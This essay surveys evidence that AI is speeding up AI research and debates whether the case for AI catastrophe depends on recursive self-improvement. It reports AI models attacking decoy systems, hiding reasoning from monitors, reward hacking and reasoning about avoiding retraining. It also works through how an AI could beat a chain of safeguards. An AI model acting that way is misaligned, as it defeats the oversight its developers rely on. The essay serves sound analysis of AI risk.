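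It is less clear whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. In February, under the previous version of its policy, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, but admitted that this was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently. Its estimates of how much progress had sped up then rose quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and thought that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

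Cotra may be right, but the figures are not quite enough to show it. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is somewhat short of a doubling, though well within the uncertainty of one. The policy also refers to progress between 2018 and 2024, while METR's baseline begins in March 2024. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. It also warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

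Outsiders can't resolve the question, because before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The company said the details could help other developers move faster. METR found no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz is more alarmed and thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully automated research less than a year away. He thinks the result should not have surprised anyone, but METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

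A company can progress twice as fast without a self-sustaining loop, and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate was well below the level needed for one. If both results are right, AI is making research much faster, but the acceleration still depends on people and computing power. METR's finding makes it more important to repeat Cunningham and colleagues' calculation with newer data.

AI seems worst at the parts of research that require judgement. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom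 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

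### Time horizons as a measure of general ability

METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a standard measure of general ability. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person rather than the model. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, reached more than 3.5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. Soon after, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos reached at least 16 hours, and METR considered its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

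In November METR published a longer set of tasks in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a press report that puts Astra's time horizon at about one working week, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours and a working year 2,000, growing from a week to a year would take between five and six doublings, or about 20 months at that rate. This is an extrapolation, not a METR forecast, and even if it were accurate, a long time horizon would still differ from general ability in several ways.

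A model that completes half of its week-long tasks is still unreliable. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, and the model could not recover from a failure, it would finish the project only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5^5). Real projects allow more second attempts, but somebody has to notice the failure. The longest tasks are also harder to calibrate, because METR's figures for how long they would take people are partly estimates, not measured times.

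The time-horizon measure covers few domains and involves little opposition. In a typical programming task, nobody notices what the model is doing and changes the defences in response. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's new tests. As Reed would expect, a time horizon built from checkable tasks favours the kinds of work models have practised most. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed METR's more creative tests but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

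In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research than METR's benchmark suggests. At an 80 per cent success rate, he writes, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections based on METR's chart implied. This is a strong reason not to treat the chart as a measure of finished work. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration and which has not published comparable figures. He may be right about the level of ability at other companies but not about how fast it is rising everywhere.

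METR describes the November tests as evidence about abilities "relevant to AI R&D acceleration", yet people often read the time horizon as a measure of how capable AI is at everything. A longer time horizon could mean that models have become better at getting past obstacles in general, or mainly at the programming and experiments that AI research requires. To tell which, METR would need tasks from fields that contribute nothing to AI research, including some in which other people try to make the model fail.

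### Christiano's forecast

In 2022, Christiano forecast that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, it would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, and probably closer to a trillion. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times, which is close enough to a doubling to allow a first test of the forecast.

Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September. Together that is about $135 billion a year, extrapolated from recent sales. Customers usually pay less than a product is worth to them, so the value is higher than the revenue. That value would reach $300 billion if customers gained about 2.2 times what they pay, and $1 trillion if they gained about 7.4 times.

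Christiano's lower figure therefore looks plausible, especially since the total leaves out Google, Meta and the Chinese developers. His median estimate probably looks too high so far. Some of the revenue also comes from AI research, which he meant to exclude, and a few fields such as programming may account for much of the rest. If the true speedup is nearer the bottom of METR's range, his condition does not yet apply and the test is premature.

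The wider pattern supports Christiano more than Yudkowsky. AI was already selling widely by the time it noticeably sped up research, the estimates of that speedup rose gradually over several models, and no unimpressive program suddenly overtook the others. But the change was fast enough to surprise close observers, and we can't infer from a speedup at one company what would happen after AI takes over the parts of research that still need human judgement.

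### Limits on research and limits on use

Developers and governments can try to slow the loop that makes AI more capable, or they can restrict what existing models do and who uses them. Some company limits do both. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks and held back larger runs until late August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the breach and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI thus responded to a dangerous skill by slowing the process that improves every skill. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September.

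Anthropic, by contrast, delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A pause in training slows progress whether people or AI systems do the research, but it does not limit the models that already exist.

Limits on automated research, the subject of the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, would aim more narrowly at recursive self-improvement. They would let companies keep training models while people stayed in charge of the work. But deciding what to prohibit is difficult. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, so a ban on fully autonomous research would probably preserve most of the present speedup. A rule that removed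 the speedup would have to cover ordinary coding assistants, and would be much harder to justify and check.

A company can also restrict what customers do with a model that is good at AI research. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card for one of its strongest public models, describes safeguards that limit the model's use in developing frontier language models. When they trigger, an Opus model answers instead. These safeguards could make it harder for other developers to speed up their own self-improvement loops, but they do not by themselves restrict Anthropic's staff. Developers also keep their newest models in-house for a time, and METR's estimate of the acceleration rose once it included those models.

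Restrictions on use are more effective against abilities that a model already has. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with plans to give defenders wider access later. It also trained the model to refuse more requests for help with attacks. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around these refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent and Sol refused 59 per cent. Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. Constantin puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI applies much of this inside the company too, and a new model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely.

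These measures address both an AI that acts by itself and a customer who wants to misuse it. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach, and added decoy systems that a model could attack instead of solving the task. Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but a model may behave better when it suspects a test. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. Astra sometimes wrote down much less of its reasoning when it knew that a monitor would read it, but a monitor that could also see a model's actions caught every successful attack on the decoys.

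OpenAI proposed another kind of limit on 30 November 2026, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for evolving limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor the models.

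OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gave the next three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their geometric mean is 0.25, so the model's perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

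Perplexity is useful because it gives developers a single number to track from one model to the next, and OpenAI calls it the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ. It is a much weaker guide to power, because better tools, longer reasoning or millions of extra copies could let an AI achieve far more without changing its perplexity. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify its published scores. A limit on perplexity might slow one source of general ability, but developers would need separate limits on what people connect the model to.

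The existing limits are also largely voluntary. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. After rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic said it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it, but this does not commit the company to pausing. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on frameworks of this kind. OpenAI argues that companies need shared standards because a cautious developer loses ground to its rivals, but its proposal leaves open how the standards would be enforced and what role governments would play.

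## Does the argument for catastrophe need self-improvement?

A ban on automated AI research would prevent a catastrophe only if AI systems could not become dangerous without such research. People argued about this after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Some critics thought the book's case relied on an intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky and Soares had barely defended. The book's defenders replied that the case didn't need one.

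### Collier's charge and Harms's reply

In her review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier called fast takeoff a "key plank" of the story MIRI had told for years. By fast takeoff she means that AI goes rapidly and sharply from below human level to above it on most or all intellectual tasks. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares need this idea to show that extinction is nearly inevitable, and she was surprised that they gave it only two sentences in their introduction. AI has improved quickly in recent years, but along fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but Collier thinks it has already spent plenty of time there.

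Harms, who works at MIRI, disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, but expects a catastrophe even if AI improves fairly slowly. He said one of the most useful things he learned from the book was that the core argument works without an explosion. Sable, the AI in the book's story, becomes a superintelligence only after people have lost control. Yudkowsky also told Collier, in response to an earlier version of her review, that he did not believe his arguments depended on fast takeoff. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Harms in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and compared reading Collier's review to arguing with a phantom.

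However, people can rely on an assumption without noticing. In 2022, Soares suspected that he or Yudkowsky had done this with different thresholds. Checking what each of the book's claims requires is more informative.

### The premises one by one

Harms did this with a list of eight claims that Peter Wildeford had drawn up for his own review. Harms asked only whether each claim needed an intelligence explosion. The table also covers whether each one needs general ability.

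| Claim in the book | Does it need self-improvement? | Does it need general ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible, and people will eventually build it | No. Machines also have advantages in speed and memory | Yes, because the AI ends up superhuman at everything |
| AI minds are alien, and nobody knows how to give them human values | No, though slower progress would leave more time to learn | No |
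| Training an AI for general competence gives it goals that don't match human values | No | Yes, because the claim is about generally competent AI |
| Nearly any AI will want power | No | No. An AI can want power without being able to get it |
| People get only one chance to give the AI the right values | Disputed | Yes, because the AI has to defeat attempts to correct it |
| Superintelligence will almost certainly lead to extinction, whoever builds it | Disputed | Yes, for the same reason |
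| The only rational response is a worldwide, verified halt to large-scale AI development | Only if near-certain extinction does | Yes, because the halt is a response to what the AI could do |
| At the very least, governments should make sure they can pause AI development later | No | A serious possibility of it is enough |

If Collier is right, the claims about only one chance and near-certain extinction need both self-improvement and general ability. If Harms is right, none of the eight claims needs self-improvement. General ability is harder to remove from the argument, because without it a misaligned AI could want to take over and still fail. MIRI's short statement of the case, *The Problem*, starts from leading AI companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to dealing with social situations.

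Collier also sees a link between self-improvement and the claim about alien minds. In her account, Yudkowsky argued in 2006 that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically while it improved itself. In the book, he and Soares expect values to go wrong because developers grow AI through training instead of designing it by hand. Collier finds it suspicious that the conclusion has stayed the same while the technology has changed completely. Harms, who remembers the history differently, says the old problem was that nobody knew how to write down the right values or a process that would find them.

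Whether or not earlier versions of the argument for catastrophe needed self-improvement, the current version does not, because ordinary training could produce the wrong goals. Repeated self-modification might make those goals drift further.

### The critical try

The disagreement is therefore about whether people would get only one chance. Collier wrote that if AI progress is slow and continuous, or even fast and continuous, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal".

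A commenter on Harms's post explained why the speed of progress might matter. In an intelligence explosion, a company's experimental system could quickly become able to take over the world, and any mistake in its values would then be permanent. Without an explosion, developers can release imperfect systems, see how they fail and fix the problems in the next version. The commenter gave the example of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved like a jealous lover towards a journalist in 2023. Developers corrected this, and later models rarely behave that way.

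Harms agrees that such practice is useful. He compares it to fighting weak enemies in a role-playing game to prepare for a powerful one. But beating the weak enemies doesn't give the player a second attempt at the powerful one. Similarly, an AI's makers may learn something when it tries to take over the world and fails, but they don't gain experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

He also compares a misaligned superintelligence to an asteroid discovered so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. What engineers have learned from flying spacecraft is relevant, but everyone dies if the attempt fails. Collier took Yudkowsky and Soares to believe that research on present AI is irrelevant to superintelligence. Harms thinks they consider it relevant but not enough.

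Another commenter offered a more exact term, a "sufficiently critical try", meaning an AI powerful enough that people would lose control of the world if they had failed to align it. Whether an AI qualifies depends on its power relative to people's ability to stop it, not on how quickly it acquired that power. A system could therefore be a critical try without being superintelligent if people's defences were weak enough, and a superintelligence might not be one if people could contain it.

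The same commenter described two optimistic views. In the first, no critical try will ever happen, because people will be able to contain each new system and correct its faults. In the second, a critical try will happen, but by then earlier AI systems will have helped people learn enough to succeed the first time. The commenter who brought up Sydney took the first view and rejected the idea of a single decisive system.

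Collier and Harms partly talk past each other because "more than one shot" can mean either more practice or more attempts at the critical try. Gradual progress clearly gives people more practice. It gives them more attempts at the critical try only if they can recover from failing it, which by definition they cannot.

### How much practice helps

Suppose that developers with no practice would have a 90 per cent chance of misaligning the critical AI, and that each earlier generation they have time to study cuts this chance by a fifth. If they can study three generations, the chance falls to

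0.9 × 0.8³ = 0.46

and if they can study ten, it falls to about 10 per cent. An intelligence explosion would make a disaster more likely because it would leave time to study fewer generations.

But if the lessons stop applying once an AI is able to take over, the chance stays at 90 per cent after ten generations or a hundred. If someone thinks the lessons are as likely to carry over as not, ten generations lower the chance only to about 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the speed of self-improvement affects how much practice people get without affecting whether that practice prepares them for a system that can defeat them.

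Harms gives one reason why it might not. An AI too weak to take over has little reason to think about doing so, since that would not help it get what it wants. The first AI able to succeed might therefore also be the first to put much effort into scheming. He is uncertain about this and says his argument doesn't depend on it.

Even without redesigning itself, an AI could also come to think so differently that old safeguards no longer detect a problem. In the book's example, an alarm that reacts to thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts might work in English and Spanish but miss the same idea once the AI thinks in terms of electricity and air pressure. A commenter on Harms's post suggested another example, a humourless monitor that cannot tell when the AI it supervises has started using sarcasm.

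The evidence from 2026 is mixed. GPT-6 Astra never went after the decoy systems that its predecessor often tried to attack, which looks like the learning from mistakes that Collier expects. But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor, so it is less certain that the underlying problem is gone. Neither model was a critical try, and people were able to pause training and change their methods after the Hugging Face breach.

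### Collier's follow-up

Clara Collier replied to Harms in the comments on his post. She agreed that she had chosen the most extreme wording and that it was inaccurate, because she had not distinguished an intelligence explosion from fast takeoff and other kinds of sudden change. She still thought the book's scenario made sense only if there was "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with human-like generality and earlier systems.

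She also said she would agree with a book that claimed there was an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. But Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that no current plan can work, so they need to explain why safeguards *will* fail, not merely why they might. She thinks gradual progress gives people a good argument that they might survive, and that the book does not adequately address it.

Her other objection was that not every misaligned superintelligence would be able to take over the world, because the outcome also depends on how people respond. This objection would apply to the book's argument even if an intelligence explosion were certain, because an explosion would make the system more intelligent without weakening the resistance it meets.

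Much of the later discussion was about whether Sable changes too abruptly. Collier pointed out that Sable first forms its plan to escape during a single 16-hour run, after its developer has adopted a new technique called parallel scaling. She argued that if Sable's abilities are only stronger versions of what earlier models could do, research on those models should help people contain it, but if they are new, the story depends on a sudden change.

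One commenter replied that Sable's thoughts are not new, since the book mentions real models from 2024 that thought about avoiding retraining, and that Sable is just the first model able to act on them successfully. The commenter attributed the change to three engineering advances and thought the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was about as large. GPT-5 had learned to use tools, practised reasoning on many kinds of difficult problems, and trained on large amounts of material written by another AI. The commenter conceded that real progress would probably look somewhat smoother than the story.

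Collier answered that no earlier AI in the story could change itself during training to become better at solving problems. She also thought the authors made their conclusion look inevitable by calling safeguards "shallow" and AI capabilities "deep", adjectives that don't explain why a particular safeguard would fail. She doubted that great technical skill would necessarily come with superhuman planning or a desire for power, and she asked why all the copies of Sable would cooperate.

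The commenters also disagreed about how well developers had handled past failures. Companies had trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get the recipes by asking in Portuguese. Collier thought most such failures were fixable and persisted mainly because companies had other priorities. Another participant mentioned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing its task. OpenAI knew that o3 had this problem before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but neither company could fix it quickly enough. The participant did not think this showed that alignment is extremely hard, and said it was unclear whether such problems resemble the ones that would matter in a catastrophe.

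### A sudden jump without self-improvement

Even if Collier is right that the near-certain version of the argument needs a sudden jump, that jump need not come from recursive self-improvement. Sable's jump comes from its human developers. A commenter imagined another case in which a company builds an enormous data centre, but its language models stop improving. A few years later, someone works out the algorithm the human brain uses and runs it on the same computers. The result could be a very large jump in ability within days or weeks, because the hardware was already there. AI researchers call such a stock of unused potential an overhang.

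Self-improvement can also happen without any jump. Harms points to the scenario *AI 2027*, whose forecasters extended existing trends and arrived at an intelligence explosion that kills everyone. He thinks Collier treats "continuous" as if it meant "slow". A smooth curve can still rise too quickly for people to react, for example if it doubles every week.

A small improvement in ability can also cause a large change in power. Suppose an AI must get past ten independent safeguards to escape, and it gets past each one 80 per cent of the time. Its chance of escaping is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If its success rate at each safeguard rises to 95 per cent, its chance of escaping rises to about 60 per cent. Tests of the individual safeguards would show steady progress, while the chance of escape would have grown more than fivefold.

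Collier's remaining objection is therefore about whether people could see the danger coming and learn from it in time. They might not if there were an intelligence explosion, if a human discovery caught them by surprise, or if they didn't know how close an AI was to being able to defeat them.

### MacAskill and Bensinger

Will MacAskill, who has written with Fin Moorhouse about a century of technological progress happening in a decade, also criticised the book. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had skipped the most important period, between AI of roughly human ability and strong superintelligence. During that period, people could use huge numbers of AI workers to help align the next system, which could help align the one after that. Alignment would then take many small steps instead of a single leap from people to superintelligence. He also argued that a misaligned AI might still be safe to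 live with if it disliked taking risks and could make deals with people.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that gradual progress would not remove the critical try. He compared it to giving a general one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly but eventually becomes large enough for a coup, and the general's behaviour before then may not show how he will act once he could win. Bensinger thinks slower progress is safer only in the way that falling off a 200-foot cliff is safer than falling off a 2,000-foot one.

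Bensinger also doubted that AI assistants could solve alignment for their makers. An AI weak enough to be safe might be as stumped as people are, or confidently wrong. One capable of solving alignment might also realize that helping was not in its interest. He argued that taking control could become the less risky choice even for a cautious AI, since people might replace it if it stayed under their control.

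MacAskill did not think these points justified near-certainty. He asked how anyone can be confident that present work, if it is relevant but insufficient, will remain insufficient once people have help from advanced AI and perhaps extra time. The comparison with the general does not answer this question. A general's past behaviour may be poor evidence of his loyalty, but that does not justify confidence that he will stage a coup. Bensinger's doubts about AI assistants are more specific, but they are predictions about systems that do not exist yet.

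Bensinger had a similar reply for people who rely on gradual progress. He noted that even Christiano, the best-known defender of that view, put the chance of an abrupt takeoff at 30 per cent in 2018. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise it to 50 per cent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics. He lost the bet. Bensinger argued that if experts are this unsure, it would be reckless to build superintelligence on the assumption that progress will be smooth.

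The exchange also shows that expecting more self-improvement does not always mean expecting more danger. MacAskill regards rapid acceleration as the central challenge. His best guess is that fully automated AI research will produce three to five years of progress in one year, and he gives a much larger software explosion a probability of 10 to 20 per cent. Yet he puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at only 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the definition. Bensinger expects new feedback loops to speed up progress, but says that the book's argument would hold without them. The two disagree more about whether people can learn to align AI in time than about whether AI will improve itself.

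Bensinger first thought MacAskill wanted governments to stand back and let companies race. MacAskill corrected him, saying he supports having the option to slow AI development and wants to slow the intelligence explosion in particular. He prefers many measures that each reduce the risk a little, while Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt. Both recommendations could make sense without self-improvement, but a halt is easier to justify if nothing less would work.

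### Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe does not use self-improvement as a premise. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written in 2021 for Open Philanthropy, he considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. These properties come close to general ability, although a system could have them without being good at everything.

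Carlsmith then estimates the probability of six claims about the world before 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
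| Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause very great damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.05

or about 5 per cent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith discusses rapid takeoff and self-improvement as things that could make it harder for people to notice and correct a problem. They mainly affect the probability that power-seeking by AI grows until people can no longer stop it. If someone thought self-improvement was impossible and therefore cut that probability from 40 to 20 per cent, the total probability of catastrophe would fall to about 2.6 per cent. If no AI could ever overcome human resistance, both probabilities would be zero.

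His argument is more modest than Yudkowsky and Soares's, and easier to defend, because it doesn't require that every misaligned AI win. Several systems could gain power at the same time, and people would have chances to respond. But its probabilities are personal judgements, and changing a few of them would change the result a lot. If every claim were given 90 per cent, the overall probability would be 53 per cent.

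Multiplying probabilities can also make catastrophe look too unlikely. In a review that Mowshowitz discusses, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised the story of Sable for combining many unlikely events: Sable develops a biological weapon and blackmails people, they give in, and the authorities don't notice. Marcus concluded that an AI's victory over humanity was possible but not inevitable. Mowshowitz objected that Sable does not need every plan to work, because it tries several approaches and prepares for some of them to fail.

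If a plan has five steps and an AI has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each, it will complete the plan about 3 per cent of the time. If it can try three independent approaches at every step, its chance at each rises to 87.5 per cent, and it completes the plan about 51 per cent of the time. General ability means finding another way when a plan fails, so Mowshowitz's reply is a good one if the AI has enough of it. But people might notice the early failures and strengthen their defences, which would make later attempts less likely to succeed.

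### The versions that survive

The claim that misaligned AI *might* cause a catastrophe does not depend on recursive self-improvement. Human developers could build a system with enough general ability to cause one, or run so many copies of a less capable system that people could not resist them. Collier, MacAskill and Carlsmith all take the possibility seriously without assuming an intelligence explosion. Self-improvement would increase the risk by giving people less time, but ruling it out would not bring the risk close to zero.

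People could also lose control gradually without self-improvement. The commenter who rejected the idea of a decisive system expected AI to take over more and more work and authority, as genetically enhanced humans might. Barnett uses the same comparison to make a hopeful argument in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. If AIs with their own goals had legal rights, they could get jobs and acquire property through trade, which might also benefit people.

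A gradual change might not be peaceful or reversible, though. Another commenter argued that people could pass the point of no return long before an AI openly seized control. One participant in the same discussion estimated that more than a tenth of the value of the S&P 500 depended on AI, and guessed that a ban on further development would cause a large market crash. If that dependence keeps growing, stopping will become more expensive every year, even without anything like a superintelligence. Mowshowitz expects that people will probably put AI in charge themselves, without needing a virus or blackmail to persuade them. AI would need less general ability for this kind of catastrophe than for a sudden takeover, because people would already have removed many of the obstacles.

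A takeover by one AI is harder to explain without self-improvement. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI doubles in ability once a year, the leader's system is only about 19 per cent more capable than the rival's. If self-improvement makes ability double every month, the leader's system is eight times as capable. A sudden discovery by people could have a similar effect, but it might leak or be easy to copy.

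Self-improvement does not guarantee a single winner either. Harms thinks several AIs could take off at about the same time, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow for thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for a good moment to act together. In that case, having several AIs would not protect people. Mowshowitz thinks competition makes the situation more dangerous because developers under pressure from rivals are less able to invest in safety.

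Near-certain extinction is the hardest version of the argument to defend. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, opens with Yudkowsky's 2022 announcement that MIRI would pursue "death with dignity". The announcement was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but Yudkowsky also wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment. Of Kraus's three questions, self-improvement bears most directly on what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives, so much of his doubt would remain even if an intelligence explosion were confirmed.

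Harms himself agreed with Collier that the book does not show that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. He said he would raise an eyebrow at anyone who became as confident as Yudkowsky from reading it. He thinks the book can still persuade people that superintelligence is extremely dangerous, and Mowshowitz adds that a large chance of an AI winning is reason enough not to build it. Both are right that a government does not need certainty to act, but the strongest claim in the book's title needs a stronger argument. If developers have years to study increasingly capable systems, Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain why nothing the developers learn would be enough, and why the first AI the developers failed to align could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.
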